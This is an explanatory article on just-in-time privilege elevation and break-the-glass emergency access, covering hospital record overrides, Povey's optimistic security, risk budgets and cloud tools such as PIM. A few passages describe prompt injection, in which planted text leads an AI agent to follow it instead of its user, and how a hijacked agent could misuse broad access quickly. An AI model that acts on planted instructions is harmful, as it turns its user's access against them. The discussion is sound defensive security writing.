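# Just-in-time elevation and break-the-glass access, for people and for AI agents

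## Restraint, restriction and the two arrangements that combine them

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what. In most organisations, each job comes with a set of permissions, and whoever holds the job has all of them at all times until someone removes them. Just-in-time elevation and break-the-glass access are two long-used alternatives. Just-in-time elevation lets a person request a powerful permission and hold it for a short time before it expires automatically. Break-the-glass access lets a person whom the system has just refused get in immediately by giving an emergency reason, but they must account for it afterwards. System administrators rely mainly on elevation and hospitals on break-the-glass, and vendors now offer elevation for AI agents as well.

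Whether a nurse can open the record of a patient on another ward, whom the nurse is not treating, depends on the hospital's records system. In one hospital, the system shows nurses only the patients on their own ward, so the nurse cannot open the record. In another, every nurse can open every record, but this nurse chooses not to, perhaps out of decency, perhaps because a colleague lost a job over something similar. In a third, the system blocks the record, but the nurse can open it immediately by typing a reason, which a privacy officer reads the next morning.

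The ward-only system is a *restriction*, a limit that the system enforces so that the actor cannot do the thing, whatever it intends. The nurse who can open every record shows *restraint*, which means the actor could do the thing but refrains because of norms, training, character or fear of consequences. The hospital that asks for a reason combines the two.

A restriction works regardless of motive. It stops a prying nurse and a thief who has the nurse's password, but it also stops the nurse when a stranger collapses in the corridor and someone needs to know about allergies. Restraint leaves the decision to the nurse, who can see the emergency when the software cannot, but it doesn't help against the thief. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, describe the same tradeoff, in which too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying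 to do their jobs and too much invites breaches.

### The basic terms

A *permission* allows one kind of access, so reading a file and changing it are separate permissions. A *grant* is a decision that gives an actor one or more permissions, with a scope and often an expiry time. A *credential* is what the actor presents to show that it holds the grant, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token that stops working after an hour. The *audit log* records who did what, on which system and when.

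Deciding on permissions person by person is slow and error-prone, so most organisations use *role-based access control*. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "ward nurse" or "database administrator", and then assigns people to roles. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the model in 1992, and by 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more worked under it. A role has to cover everything its holders might need on any day, so on a given day each of them has permissions they don't need. Permission that someone holds all the time, whether or not their current work needs it, is called *standing access*.

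Standing access is hard to reconcile with the principle of *least privilege*, one of the oldest rules in the field. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can do only as much harm as the privileges behind it allow. They added that the principle leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

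The rule limits how long access lasts as well as how broad it is, though people usually read it as being about breadth. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), an explainer from IBM, which sells such systems, makes the point about time with the example of an administrator who needs a certain database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any hour of any day. Anyone who steals the administrator's credentials can do the same.

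Least privilege applies to software too. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which include AI agents. An *AI agent* is a program built around a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending email. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming message, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, observes that many companies give agents access the way they give it to staff, with one fixed set of credentials for everything the role might ever need. Noyan argues that this was a compromise for people, because nobody could feasibly tailor access to each task. An agent set up this way also has more access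 than any one task needs, and anyone who hijacks it, for example by prompt injection, can use all of that access.

### Four questions

*Just-in-time elevation* grants a powerful permission on request for a limited time, then withdraws it automatically. The time limit starts when an approver or an automatic policy grants the request. The limit can be long. The British Cabinet Office's *Principle of Least Privilege*, for example, allows the office's teams sessions of up to 12 hours.

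With an *emergency override*, or break-the-glass access, the system first refuses access, and the user overrides the refusal by stating a reason. The system records the use so that someone can review it. HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes a typical medical version. HealtheConnections runs an exchange through which separate healthcare organisations see each other's patient records, and its override lets a user view a record without the patient's consent, but only in a medical emergency.

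To tell just-in-time elevation from break-the-glass access, it helps to ask who decides that the access is warranted, whether they decide before or after the access is used, what expires, and what is left to the user's conduct. Both arrangements fall between standing access and a plain bar.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Before or after use | What expires | Left to the user's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
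| Plain bar | Whoever wrote the policy | Before, once for all cases | Nothing, as there is no permission | Nothing |
| Just-in-time elevation | An approver or an automatic policy | Before, at each request | The permission | Everything inside the window and scope |
| Emergency override | The user, whom a reviewer later judges | After | The opened access, usually within a short time | Whether to open, and what to do then |
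| Standing access | Whoever assigned the role | Before, once, when the job began | Nothing | Everything the role covers, at all times |

With the override, the person who wants access also approves it. This is unusual, but on a hospital ward at three in the morning there may be no one else to ask.

An organisation can also keep standing access and add logs, review and sanctions, an arrangement called *trust-plus-audit*. The hospital with open records probably does this. A nurse there may face the same questions the next morning as a nurse who used an override, but never had to stop at a block and give a reason for opening the record.

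The phrase "break glass" has other uses, which causes confusion. Badman and Kosinski use it for an elevation that skips the approver because a production system has failed overnight, with heavy logging, a tight time limit and real-time alerts to compensate. In GCSB's *Privileged Access Management* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, a break-glass account is a highly privileged account that sits unused until the normal administrator accounts fail. It belongs to no individual and its password never expires; one suggestion is to split the password between two safes. This differs from a hospital override, which depends on a named person doing the overriding. After someone uses a shared account, an investigator has to identify them from other evidence, such as who opened the safes.

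### Where restriction stops and restraint takes over

Elevation restricts when a person holds a permission and how widely it reaches. An engineer with a two-hour grant on one database cannot access other databases, or that one after the grant expires. Within those limits, only the engineer's own restraint prevents misuse. A grant that lets the engineer read the customer table to repair it also lets them copy it. A narrower scope and a shorter window reduce how much the organisation has to trust the engineer, but they do not remove the need for trust, because a grant that cannot be misused is usually too limited for the work.

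Some people think the remaining trust is too much. IASME's *Just Enough or Just in Time* explains that Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for basic security, does not accept just-in-time administrator rights for any length of time. IASME, which administers the scheme, wants the user to type an administrator password at the moment of need, or to ask someone who has one. That interruption may lead the user to question and refuse a request that comes from a phishing attack. During an open window there need be no such interruption, so a malicious program that the user started by mistake could run with full rights. Restraint can therefore fail through deception as well as through bad character, and an AI agent that has been deceived by a prompt injection is in much the same position as that user.

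The override restricts almost nothing, because any eligible user who gives a reason gets in, and the software has no good way to tell a true reason from a false one. But the nurse must get past a block before opening the stranger's record, so it can't be opened with a careless click. The log ties the access to the nurse's name, and somebody will ask about it. These measures strengthen restraint, but they do little to stop a person who does not mind being questioned or who expects to be gone before anyone asks.

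Even with these arrangements, some restrictions usually remain. HealtheConnections offers its override only to organisations that routinely manage medical emergencies. A designer can also set a *ceiling*, which rules out certain permissions, or combinations of permissions, however good the reason for the request.

Just-in-time elevation turns into standing access with a form to fill in if the approver grants every request without scrutiny, and so does the break-the-glass override if nobody reads the reasons given for using it.

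### Povey's optimistic security

Offices used these arrangements before computers did. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a manager may open an employee's locked file cabinet, but only after borrowing the key from a security office that logs the loan. They discussed a software equivalent called a "prescript", a rule that triggers some action when a person uses their authority to change who has access to an object. The action might be to log the person's name, delay the change for a day, or hold it until a second person attempts the same change or a designated person gives a signal. Logging without delay is an early form of the override, and waiting for the designated person is an early form of approved elevation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought prescripts were essential to modelling real authority and noted that nobody had developed the idea very far.

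They were less enthusiastic about using records *in place of* prevention. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet works as a detector because a thief has to damage the cabinet to get in. But a break-in on a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the stored traces. An override has the same weakness if its users can alter the log.

Dean Povey, of Queensland University of Technology, made the case for the override in his 1999 paper "Optimistic Security". Zurko's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)* gives a first-hand account of the presentation. Povey began with the example of a hospital on a stormy night, when the only bridge is down and the night staff need information that they cannot normally see. Under traditional security, they are denied access and the patient dies. Nobody could have written access rules beforehand to cover the bridge being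 down, and Povey held that making a system aware of changing circumstances in general is virtually impossible.

A companion paper, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999), gives the argument more fully. Povey sorts user actions into legitimate ones, which the system explicitly allows; dangerous ones, which it explicitly forbids; and questionable ones, which may be perfectly proper but need privileges the user does not normally have. In Povey's example, a user with a deadline comes in early, finds that the printer configuration has changed, and cannot find the administrator. An administrator can prepare an authorised route for needs that come up regularly, but this one will probably come up only once. Ordinary access control treats questionable actions as dangerous and refuses them, whereas Povey proposed treating them as legitimate and checking them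 afterwards.

That reverses another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses whatever it has no explicit reason to permit. They argue convincingly that a mistake in a rule that gives permission is soon found, because someone with a proper need is refused and complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets people in and may go unnoticed.

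Povey replied by confining the reversal to questionable actions and attaching conditions. The system still blocks dangerous actions. For questionable ones, it must identify which user acted, keep enough evidence to establish what changed, and have a way to undo the change. Povey built a prototype, tudo, for the Solaris operating system. A user who wanted to edit the printer file ran the editor through tudo and typed a password; tudo checked each file operation against a policy and saved what an administrator would need to restore the file later. Povey acknowledged that the undoing was imperfect. Other programs could read the altered files before any administrator had judged the session, so a user could create a weakness in one session and exploit it in another, and a later rollback might not repair all the damage.

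The trouble with undoing is more serious in hospitals, because an administrator can restore an altered file but can't make a nurse forget a record. Povey named health care as a setting where optimism might suit, because the work is collaborative and urgent and staff can "clean up the mess later". Tudo, however, protected the integrity of data, and a nurse who opens a stranger's record out of curiosity changes nothing in it. Against that kind of misuse, Povey's scheme can rely only on knowing who looked and on *after-the-fact review*, the examination of recorded accesses to decide whether each was justified.

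Povey stated that the scheme assumes users generally behave well, questionable needs arise rarely, and an administrator can repair what goes wrong. Zurko also notes that the technique assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users. Workshop participants then discussed whether it could be applied to hostile automata, including "somewhat trusted" code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

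## Choosing between permanent access, access on request, an emergency override and a bar

The designer of an access scheme starts by listing the permissions and assigning each to one of four classes: standing access, just-in-time elevation, emergency override or a bar. Most organisations need all four.

Five facts about a permission mostly determine which of the four options suits it: how often staff need it, how serious a delay would be, how harmful misuse would be, whether anyone could undo the misuse, and whether anyone would notice it. The table applies them to five permissions in an imaginary hospital.

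| Permission | How often needed | Cost of delay | Harm of misuse | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records on one's own ward | Hourly | High | Moderate | No | Rarely | Standing access |
| Read any other patient's record | Now and then, without warning | Possibly a life | Moderate | No | Only by reviewing logs | Emergency override |
| Reconfigure the records server | A few times a month, usually planned | Low | High | Mostly | Usually | Just-in-time elevation |
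| Delete the live database | Almost never | Low | Very high | Only from a backup | At once | Elevation with a human approver, or a bar |
| Alter the audit log | Never | None | High, as it hides other misuse | No | No | Bar |

Frequent need favours permanent access, because people who must give a reason twenty times a shift soon type anything in the box, and no reviewer can keep up. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of all record accesses used the emergency override, too many for anyone to monitor. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that frequent need doesn't make a permission safe to hold permanently. An administrator who reconfigures the server every week may still be better off requesting the permission each time.

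The risk of irreversible misuse is a reason to bar access or require an approver. Parkinson and colleagues, writing about AI agents, would put any power whose misuse can't be undone behind a ceiling or an approval for each use, because a disclosure takes seconds and a time limit comes too late to stop it. Applied strictly, that advice would forbid the hospital override, since nobody can undo the reading of a record, but waiting for an approver could kill the patient. Misuse is worse when it is irreversible, but the designer still has to weigh it against the harm of refusing access.

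### Weighing misuse against refusal

A simple rule does the weighing for the override. Let *q* be the share of uses that are improper, *H* the harm of an improper use and *D* the harm of refusing a proper one. If the system lets everyone through, the average cost per request is *q* × *H*. If it refuses everyone, only the proper requests suffer, and the average cost is (1 − *q*) × *D*. The override therefore beats a bar when

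*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *D*, which is the same as *q* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives and a doctor needs the record to check for allergies. Let the harm of blocking a justified opening (*D*) be 50 and the harm of an unjustified opening (*H*) be 5, in arbitrary units. The override is better than the bar unless the share of openings that are unjustified (*q*) exceeds 50/55, or about 91%. Even if half of all openings were idle curiosity, the expected harm per request would be 2.5 units with the override and 25 with the bar.

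For deleting a production database (the live one the organisation runs on), *D* might be 1, since a proper deletion can nearly always wait, and *H* might be 1,000. The override is then better than the bar only if *q* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If one deletion in a hundred were improper, the expected harm per request would be 10 units with the override and about 1 with the bar.

A designer can also change the inputs. After-the-fact review lowers *q* if people expect it to catch them. Suppose *H* is 100 and *D* is 50 for a celebrity's record, which a newspaper might pay for. The override is then better only if *q* is below 33%, so if 40 of every 100 openings are improper, the bar is better. If review deters half of the snoopers, 20 of the remaining 80 openings are improper, *q* falls to 25%, and the override is better. Backups lower *H*. If a tested backup cuts the harm of a wrongful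 deletion from 1,000 to 20, the threshold for the database rises from 0.1% to nearly 5%. But a backup doesn't reduce the harm if a thief copies the database instead of deleting it.

The same arithmetic applies to just-in-time elevation. Suppose an approver stops a share *s* of improper requests and lets every proper one through after a wait that does harm *d*. An approver is better than an override when *q* × *s* × *H* is more than (1 − *q*) × *d*. For the database, if *q* is 0.5%, *s* is 90% and *d* is 0.1, the expected harm per request is 5 units with an override, about 1 with a bar and about 0.6 with an approver, so elevation is the best of the three. For the unconscious patient, the wait does 20 units of harm, far more than an approver could prevent.

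### Where the rule fails

The rule needs *H* and *D* in the same unit, which is difficult for some harms. Salim and colleagues concede that a hospital may be unable to put a dollar value on failing to provide care. One alternative is to work backwards from *q*. If one opening in ten is improper, a bar is right only if one act of snooping is more than nine times as bad as refusing access in one emergency. Most people can judge whether it is without putting a price on either.

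Another difficulty is that hardly anyone knows *q*. A hospital can count how often staff use the override, but it learns how many uses were improper only by investigating them, and some snoopers will have a plausible story. This hardly matters for the unconscious patient, since any reasonable guess is far below 91%, but it matters a great deal for the database. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in a thousand is improper, a reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 uses and find nothing wrong. No organisation has that many deletions of a production database to review, so none can show that it meets the threshold. That is a good reason to keep such powers behind an approver or a bar, even where the staff are trusted.

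The rule also relies on averages, so an organisation that could survive a hundred small leaks but not a single ruinous one should be more cautious than *q* × *H* suggests.

### How NIST words the override

Official standards also recognise the override. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards from which organisations select. Its control AC-3, "Access Enforcement", covers making systems apply the access rules, and one of its optional enhancements, AC-3(10), is titled "Audited Override of Access Control Mechanisms". The current text, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, requires an organisation to "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" under conditions, and by roles, that the organisation defines. NIST's guidance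 limits the override to those conditions, such as a threat to human life or an event that endangers a critical mission.

Most of the designer's work is filling in the two blanks, for conditions and roles. "Clinical need" would cover nearly everything a hospital does, whereas "a patient who cannot consent and whose treatment cannot wait" is specific enough for a reviewer to check a reason against it. The previous revision, reproduced in csf.tools' *AC-3*, had a blank only for conditions, so an organisation could comply without deciding who was allowed to override. The enhancement itself sets no deadline for reviewing the records in either version, so an organisation that logs every override but never reads the log could claim to have followed the wording.

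### Charging people for risk

An audited override handles emergencies. Several researchers also wanted a way to handle ordinary work in which a person has a good reason to see something just outside their role. They proposed charging for access according to its risk and giving each person a limited budget.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed this in 2004 after reviewing how the government protects classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel found that some military users were avoiding the classification system altogether by treating images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protecting them with improvised practices. This complicates the rule above, which assumes that people give up when they are barred. If they find a way round the bar, the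 organisation suffers the misuse anyway and has no log of it.

The panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year. The number had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk, and the panel called minimising risk "the wrong metric". The government should then share information more freely until the risk reached the level it had accepted.

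JASON proposed counting risk in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access required more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the panel's reasoning that showing a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy, so someone short of tokens would have a reason to choose the screen. Parkinson and colleagues report that the panel suggested a yearly refill, and that an employee who ran out would have to ask a manager for more.

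JASON did not explain how to calculate what a token was worth. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, supplied a method. In ordinary multi-level security, documents have sensitivity levels, people have clearance levels, and the system refuses anyone whose clearance is too low. Cheng and colleagues replaced the refusal with an estimate of risk, the value of the information multiplied by the probability that the reader discloses it, which is *q* × *H* under another name. Part of the probability comes from a "temptation index". In their worked example, where each level is worth ten times the one below, the index is

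10^(document level − clearance level) / (11 − document level).

An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability. For a person cleared to level 5, the probability of giving in to temptation is about 6% for a level-5 document, 27% for level 6 and practically 100% for level 7. A separate estimate covers accidental disclosure.

The system allows access below a "soft boundary" of risk and refuses it above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing, and deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. Together, these budgets cap the risk the organisation takes through such exceptions. A user who has used up their budget keeps only ordinary access. Cheng and colleagues also wanted to reward people who achieved more for the risk they took, so that nobody would simply avoid risk.

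They admit that the probabilities are guesses, but reply that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour, so it is better to guess openly. That is fair, but the 27% figure follows from the constants they chose for the curve and is not a measurement. Their method does provide a consistent ranking of requests by risk and a limit on the total.

Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, extended the scheme by letting employees trade tokens. Someone who ran out could bid for more or choose a less risky form of access. In simulations, the market produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than having managers hand out the tokens. But the simulated employees were by assumption rational and selfish, and could put a value on what they hoped to learn, which is hard for an analyst who doesn't yet know what a document contains.

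*Budget-aware role-based access control*, a 2013 paper by Farzad Salim and colleagues, describes a model that charges users each time they use a permission. They pay a base price for permissions their role includes and a higher price for the rest. The cost of a task starts from the worst that a malicious user could do with it, so nobody has to estimate *q*. Salim first developed the model in a 2012 doctoral thesis, *Approaches to access control under uncertainty*. Salim and colleagues objected that fuzzy multi-level security charged nothing for the misuse of access people already had, and gave the largest budgets to those with the highest clearance, who could do the most damage.

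The budget lasts for a fixed round and limits how much damage one person can do in that time. A clerk entitled to open any record still cannot copy all of them, because the budget runs out first. Auditors can also use exhausted budgets to decide whom to look at. But Salim and colleagues start from the principle that nothing must interfere with the delivery of care, and a doctor whose budget ran out during a bad night would be refused access, which is what they set out to avoid. A hospital would have to let the doctor continue and treat the overspending as a reason for review.

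These researchers foresaw many of the problems with pricing. As Parkinson and colleagues recount, JASON wanted tokens to reach people with as little disruption as possible, and Salim worried about the burden of budget decisions, since people would have to consider a price at every step of their work. Salim and colleagues also found that having to set a price for every task was a barrier. Molloy and colleagues discuss hoarding. Tokens are scarce by design, so an employee who refuses to sell theirs can leave others without access. Making budgets expire discourages hoarding but tempts people to spend, and Salim and colleagues asked whether users would use up whatever was left before the round ended.

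Parkinson and colleagues want to revive pricing for AI agents, under the name *elastic least privilege*, partly because software can compare prices at every step, which people would find tiring. For people, the limit is probably more useful than the prices. A hospital can set a limit on override openings per shift and alert a reviewer when someone passes it, without deciding what any record is worth.

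## Running time-limited elevation for system administrators

In the imaginary hospital, reconfiguring the records server was a job for just-in-time elevation. If the hospital runs that server on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it could grant the permission temporarily through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Microsoft's account and sign-in service, Entra. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have similar tools, called Privileged Access Manager and Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM) respectively. The steps are much the same in each, and the organisation has to make most of the important choices itself.

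### Eligibility and the request

In PIM, an administrator with an *active* assignment to a role has its permissions all the time, which is standing access, while one with an *eligible* assignment gets them only after activating the role. Moving to elevation mostly means changing active assignments to eligible ones.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a security baseline for Microsoft's cloud that requires time-limited elevation for the most powerful roles. CISA lists eight, including Global Administrator, which controls an organisation's entire Entra set-up. One rule, reproduced in Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.4v1*, bans permanent active assignments to these roles. According to Maester, a tool that tests organisations against the baseline, some accounts used by software are exempt because the software cannot activate a role. Google's product, by contrast, lets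 automated accounts and AI agents request elevation, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*.

Google calls its version of eligibility an *entitlement*. It specifies who may make a request, which roles they can get, the longest time they can keep them, and whether they must give a reason or get approval.

A reason helps only if someone can check it. "Maintenance" could describe anything, but "raise the connection limit on the records server, ticket 4127" gives the approver something to look up and a later reviewer something to compare with the log. PIM can also require a ticket number, but Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* says the field is for information only. PIM doesn't check the number against any ticketing system, so it accepts an invented one. Google suggests using an automated account as the approver and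 having it look up the ticket.

An administrator can request a whole role across many systems or access to a single resource. A broad grant is easier to set up and helps when the administrator doesn't yet know which machine is causing a fault. A narrow grant limits the damage if the request is dishonest or an intruder has taken over the account. An entitlement can include up to 30 roles, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, but requesters can ask for only the roles and resources they need.

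Microsoft is previewing a similar feature. A person eligible for the Contributor role, which allows changes, can activate the read-only Reader role instead. Contributor's rules on approval and time limits still apply, so requesting Reader saves administrators no trouble, and many will probably keep requesting Contributor.

### Authentication and approval

PIM can require *multifactor authentication*, a second proof of identity such as a phone prompt or a hardware key, before a user activates a role. With the basic setting, PIM may not ask for this proof again if the user has already given it in the same session. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026), by the security firm Compass Security, reports that even Global Administrator had only this basic protection in many of the client systems the firm inspected. An intruder who had stolen an already authenticated session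 might therefore be able to activate that role.

A stricter setting makes users authenticate again when they activate a role, though they can then activate other roles for ten minutes without another prompt. Even this check applies only at activation. Microsoft acknowledges that someone can activate a role on an approved device and then use it from an unapproved one. An intruder with a stolen session can also wait for the real administrator to activate the role. Microsoft's remedy is to apply the device rules to eligible users all the time.

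Approval is the other check at this stage. Without it, an eligible role can become active within seconds, and Microsoft warns that someone who steals a Global Administrator's credentials could take over almost immediately. CISA therefore requires approval for that role. Maester's *CISA.MS.AAD.7.6* adds that approval requests can reveal an attack in progress, because the approver sees a request that no colleague made.

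An automatic rule is faster than a person and works at night. It can check that a ticket is open and that the requester is on call, but not easily whether the proposed work makes sense. Compass Security recommends human approval for the most powerful roles, which people need only for short and specific tasks. It advises against human approval for the lesser roles that service desk staff use every day, because approvers would tire of the requests and add little security.

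Some organisations vary the approval rule by time of day. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes one company's rules for using Google's product. Staff need approval from a peer or manager during business hours, but get full access without approval during on-call hours. This lets staff make urgent repairs overnight without waiting, but an intruder who knows the rule will also prefer to act then, so those grants need an alert that somebody will see.

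Approvers can also be a bottleneck. Microsoft recommends naming at least two, so that work can continue when one is away. Google allows two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each, and a single refusal ends the request. Undecided requests expire after 24 hours. Requesters can schedule a grant up to seven days ahead, which avoids most of the waiting for planned maintenance.

The elevation system needs protection too. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-1969* describes a flaw in AWS's TEAM that let a user alter a valid request and fake its approval. A later release fixed it. Microsoft also warns that anyone who manages the sign-in policies behind PIM can weaken or remove the activation checks, so the organisation should treat those people as highly privileged even if they never work on a server.

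### Activation, recording and expiry

Badman and Kosinski distinguish three ways for the system to give an administrator the permission once the request is approved.

*Temporary elevation* adds the permission to the person's ordinary account and later removes it. This needs little preparation, and the log lists their actions under their usual account name. But any malicious program already running under that account also gets the permission.

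An *ephemeral account* exists only for the duration of a task, so there is no account to steal between tasks. Badman and Kosinski recommend ephemeral accounts for high-risk systems and outside contractors. The organisation must be able to create and delete accounts reliably on every system involved, and must record who used each account.

A *vaulted account* is an administrator account that several people take turns using, and the vault changes its password after each session. This suits equipment that has only one administrator account, but investigators need the vault's records to work out who was using the account.

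The organisation needs a grant record, which shows who asked for access, why, who approved it, and when it began and ended, and a session record, which shows what the administrator did with that access. A reviewer with only the grant record can tell that an administrator had access to a server for two hours, but not whether they copied the patient database. Google deletes finished grants from Privileged Access Manager after 30 days, though its audit logs keep the events for longer. Both records should go to a system that the administrator cannot alter, even while elevated.

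PIM lets an organisation set the maximum window for an Azure role from 1 to 24 hours, and Google allows 30 minutes to 7 days. A short window gives an intruder less time, but it can also cut off an administrator halfway through moving a database, which could leave the system in a worse state than before. Compass Security suggests 2 to 4 hours for the most powerful roles and 10 to 12 for the lesser ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2022) uses eight hours in a worked example for PIM and tells organisations to choose according to their needs.

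Users can ask for less than the maximum time, but Compass Security found that they often don't change the setting, and that many organisations allow more than four hours. It is safer to set the maximum near the length of a typical job and let people ask again if a job takes longer. Google also lets users end a grant early.

An administrator's access can last longer than the elevation window. In TEAM, a session opened just before the window closes can stay valid afterwards, and AWS suggests limiting sessions to, for example, one hour. A two-hour window could then give up to three hours of access, compared with up to 14 hours if sessions last 12. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* likewise warns that removing a role takes time to spread through the system.

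Administrators remain eligible after their elevation expires and can request it again, so somebody must periodically check who should stay eligible. PIM can list people who haven't activated a role for a chosen number of days, up to 100. Inactivity alone doesn't justify removing someone, because a deputy who covers for one colleague's holidays may go months without needing the role. PIM can also set an end date on eligibility, so forgotten assignments lapse automatically.

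### Counting privilege-hours

A *privilege-hour* is one account holding a powerful permission for one hour. Twenty administrators with standing access accumulate 20 × 168 = 3,360 privilege-hours a week. If they instead make a total of 40 two-hour activations, they accumulate 80, which is 97.6% fewer, though the reduction depends on how people use the scheme.

| Arrangement | Privilege-hours a week | Reduction |
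|---|---|---|
| Twenty administrators with standing access | 3,360 | None |
| Forty activations of two hours | 80 | 97.6% |
| Forty activations of eight hours | 320 | 90.5% |
| All twenty active for five eight-hour days | 800 | 76.2% |

These percentages would measure the fall in risk only if an intruder arrived at a random moment, had to act immediately and couldn't activate the role. Real intruders can often wait. Badman and Kosinski cite IBM's own research, in which breaches involving stolen credentials took about 246 days to contain. Over those 35 weeks, a victim who activated the role twice a week would open about 70 windows. An intruder who can activate the role without an approver doesn't need to wait, because the account is eligible at any time. Most of the benefit against stolen accounts therefore comes from the checks at activation, and the short window adds to it.

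The sum also leaves out misuse during an approved grant. A dishonest administrator can still copy the patient database within the two hours.

Changes made during the elevation window can outlast it. An administrator with a suitable role could create a second account, give it a permanent role and keep using it after the first account's elevation expires. Where possible, the organisation should keep the power to assign roles out of ordinary grants, and it should alert someone whenever a person uses that power.

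Time limits give the least protection against software, which can do damage in seconds. A malicious program that needs 30 seconds to copy a database could copy it 240 times in a two-hour window. Cutting the window to five minutes would still leave time for ten copies. The same is true of a hijacked AI agent.

Narrowing the scope of each grant works better against a fast attacker than shortening its window. Suppose the hospital has ten servers and issues forty two-hour grants a week. If each grant covers all ten servers, that comes to 800 server-hours a week; if each covers one, it comes to 80. Halving the window to one hour would cut the 800 to 400, but a fast program could still reach all ten servers in that hour. If the grant covers one server, the program can reach only that one, however fast it is.

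### Unused permissions and adoption

The case for elevation depends on people and programs holding many permissions they rarely use. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Vendors of access tools benefit from such figures, and cloud roles bundle so many permissions that a low percentage is unsurprising. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software automatically. The study found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed, which is strong evidence about automated scripts but not about human administrators.

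An unused permission may still be necessary. An administrator might go a year without restoring a backup and then need to do it urgently. Elevation suits this case because the administrator stays eligible for the permission but has it only when it is needed.

There is less evidence on adoption. One independent figure comes from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), which reports that 22% of Australian government bodies reached the second maturity level across all eight of the directorate's main security strategies in 2025. One of those strategies is restricting administrator privileges. But a body could miss that level because it was slow to install software updates, so the figure doesn't show how many use elevation.

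Compass Security's inspections suggest that organisations that own PIM don't reliably use it. Some clients had paid for licences that include PIM but still assigned the Global Administrator role permanently. Others put that role under PIM but left equally sensitive roles outside it. Some cited PIM as a reason for skipping other protections. Compass Security calls these weaknesses common but gives no counts, and its clients may not be typical.

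*Using Azure AD Privileged Identity Management for elevated access* describes Microsoft's own use of PIM. After adopting it, Microsoft cut the number of people who could become Global Administrator by 83% and removed every permanent holder except one emergency account. Microsoft is writing about its own product, but the example shows that a very large organisation can run with almost no permanent Global Administrators. Much of the improvement may have come from reviewing who needed the role, which any organisation can do without buying anything.

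### Signs that the scheme is failing

Microsoft gives only one of PIM's built-in alerts a high severity rating, the alert for roles assigned outside PIM. Such assignments skip the approval, the time limit and much of the monitoring, and an attacker may have made them. CISA's baseline forbids them for highly privileged roles, in a rule that Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.5v1* reproduces. Comparing each month the list of everyone who has the role with the list of everyone who got it through PIM will reveal these accounts.

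Another alert, rated low, appears when someone activates the same role too often. Microsoft says this can be a sign of an attack, and suggests checking that the window is long enough for the work. A longer window will stop the alert but won't reduce exposure, because an administrator who renews a two-hour grant all day is as exposed as one with an eight-hour grant. It is better to ask why they keep needing the role. If they need it for one harmless task, such as reading a status page, the organisation can give them standing permission for that task and still require elevation for everything else.

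Microsoft's list has no alert for careless approval, so the organisation has to look for it in the records. An approver who decides fifty requests in a month, refuses none and typically takes six seconds is not opening the tickets. This may be innocent, since colleagues sometimes agree the work by phone before making the request. A security team can test for carelessness by submitting a few requests with the wrong ticket number and counting how many are approved. People who approve requests from AI agents also become careless as they tire.

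Copied reasons are also easy to count. If 300 of 400 requests give "maintenance" as the reason, the field is useless to reviewers. Sometimes the reason repeats because the job is routine, such as a weekly update. An automatic rule can then approve that job on its usual server at its scheduled time, so human approvers have fewer requests to read.

### Emergency administrator accounts

An organisation that relies entirely on elevation can lock itself out. According to Microsoft, this can happen if a mobile network failure stops administrators from receiving the codes they need to activate a role, if the separate service that checks their passwords is down, or if the last person with Global Administrator access leaves.

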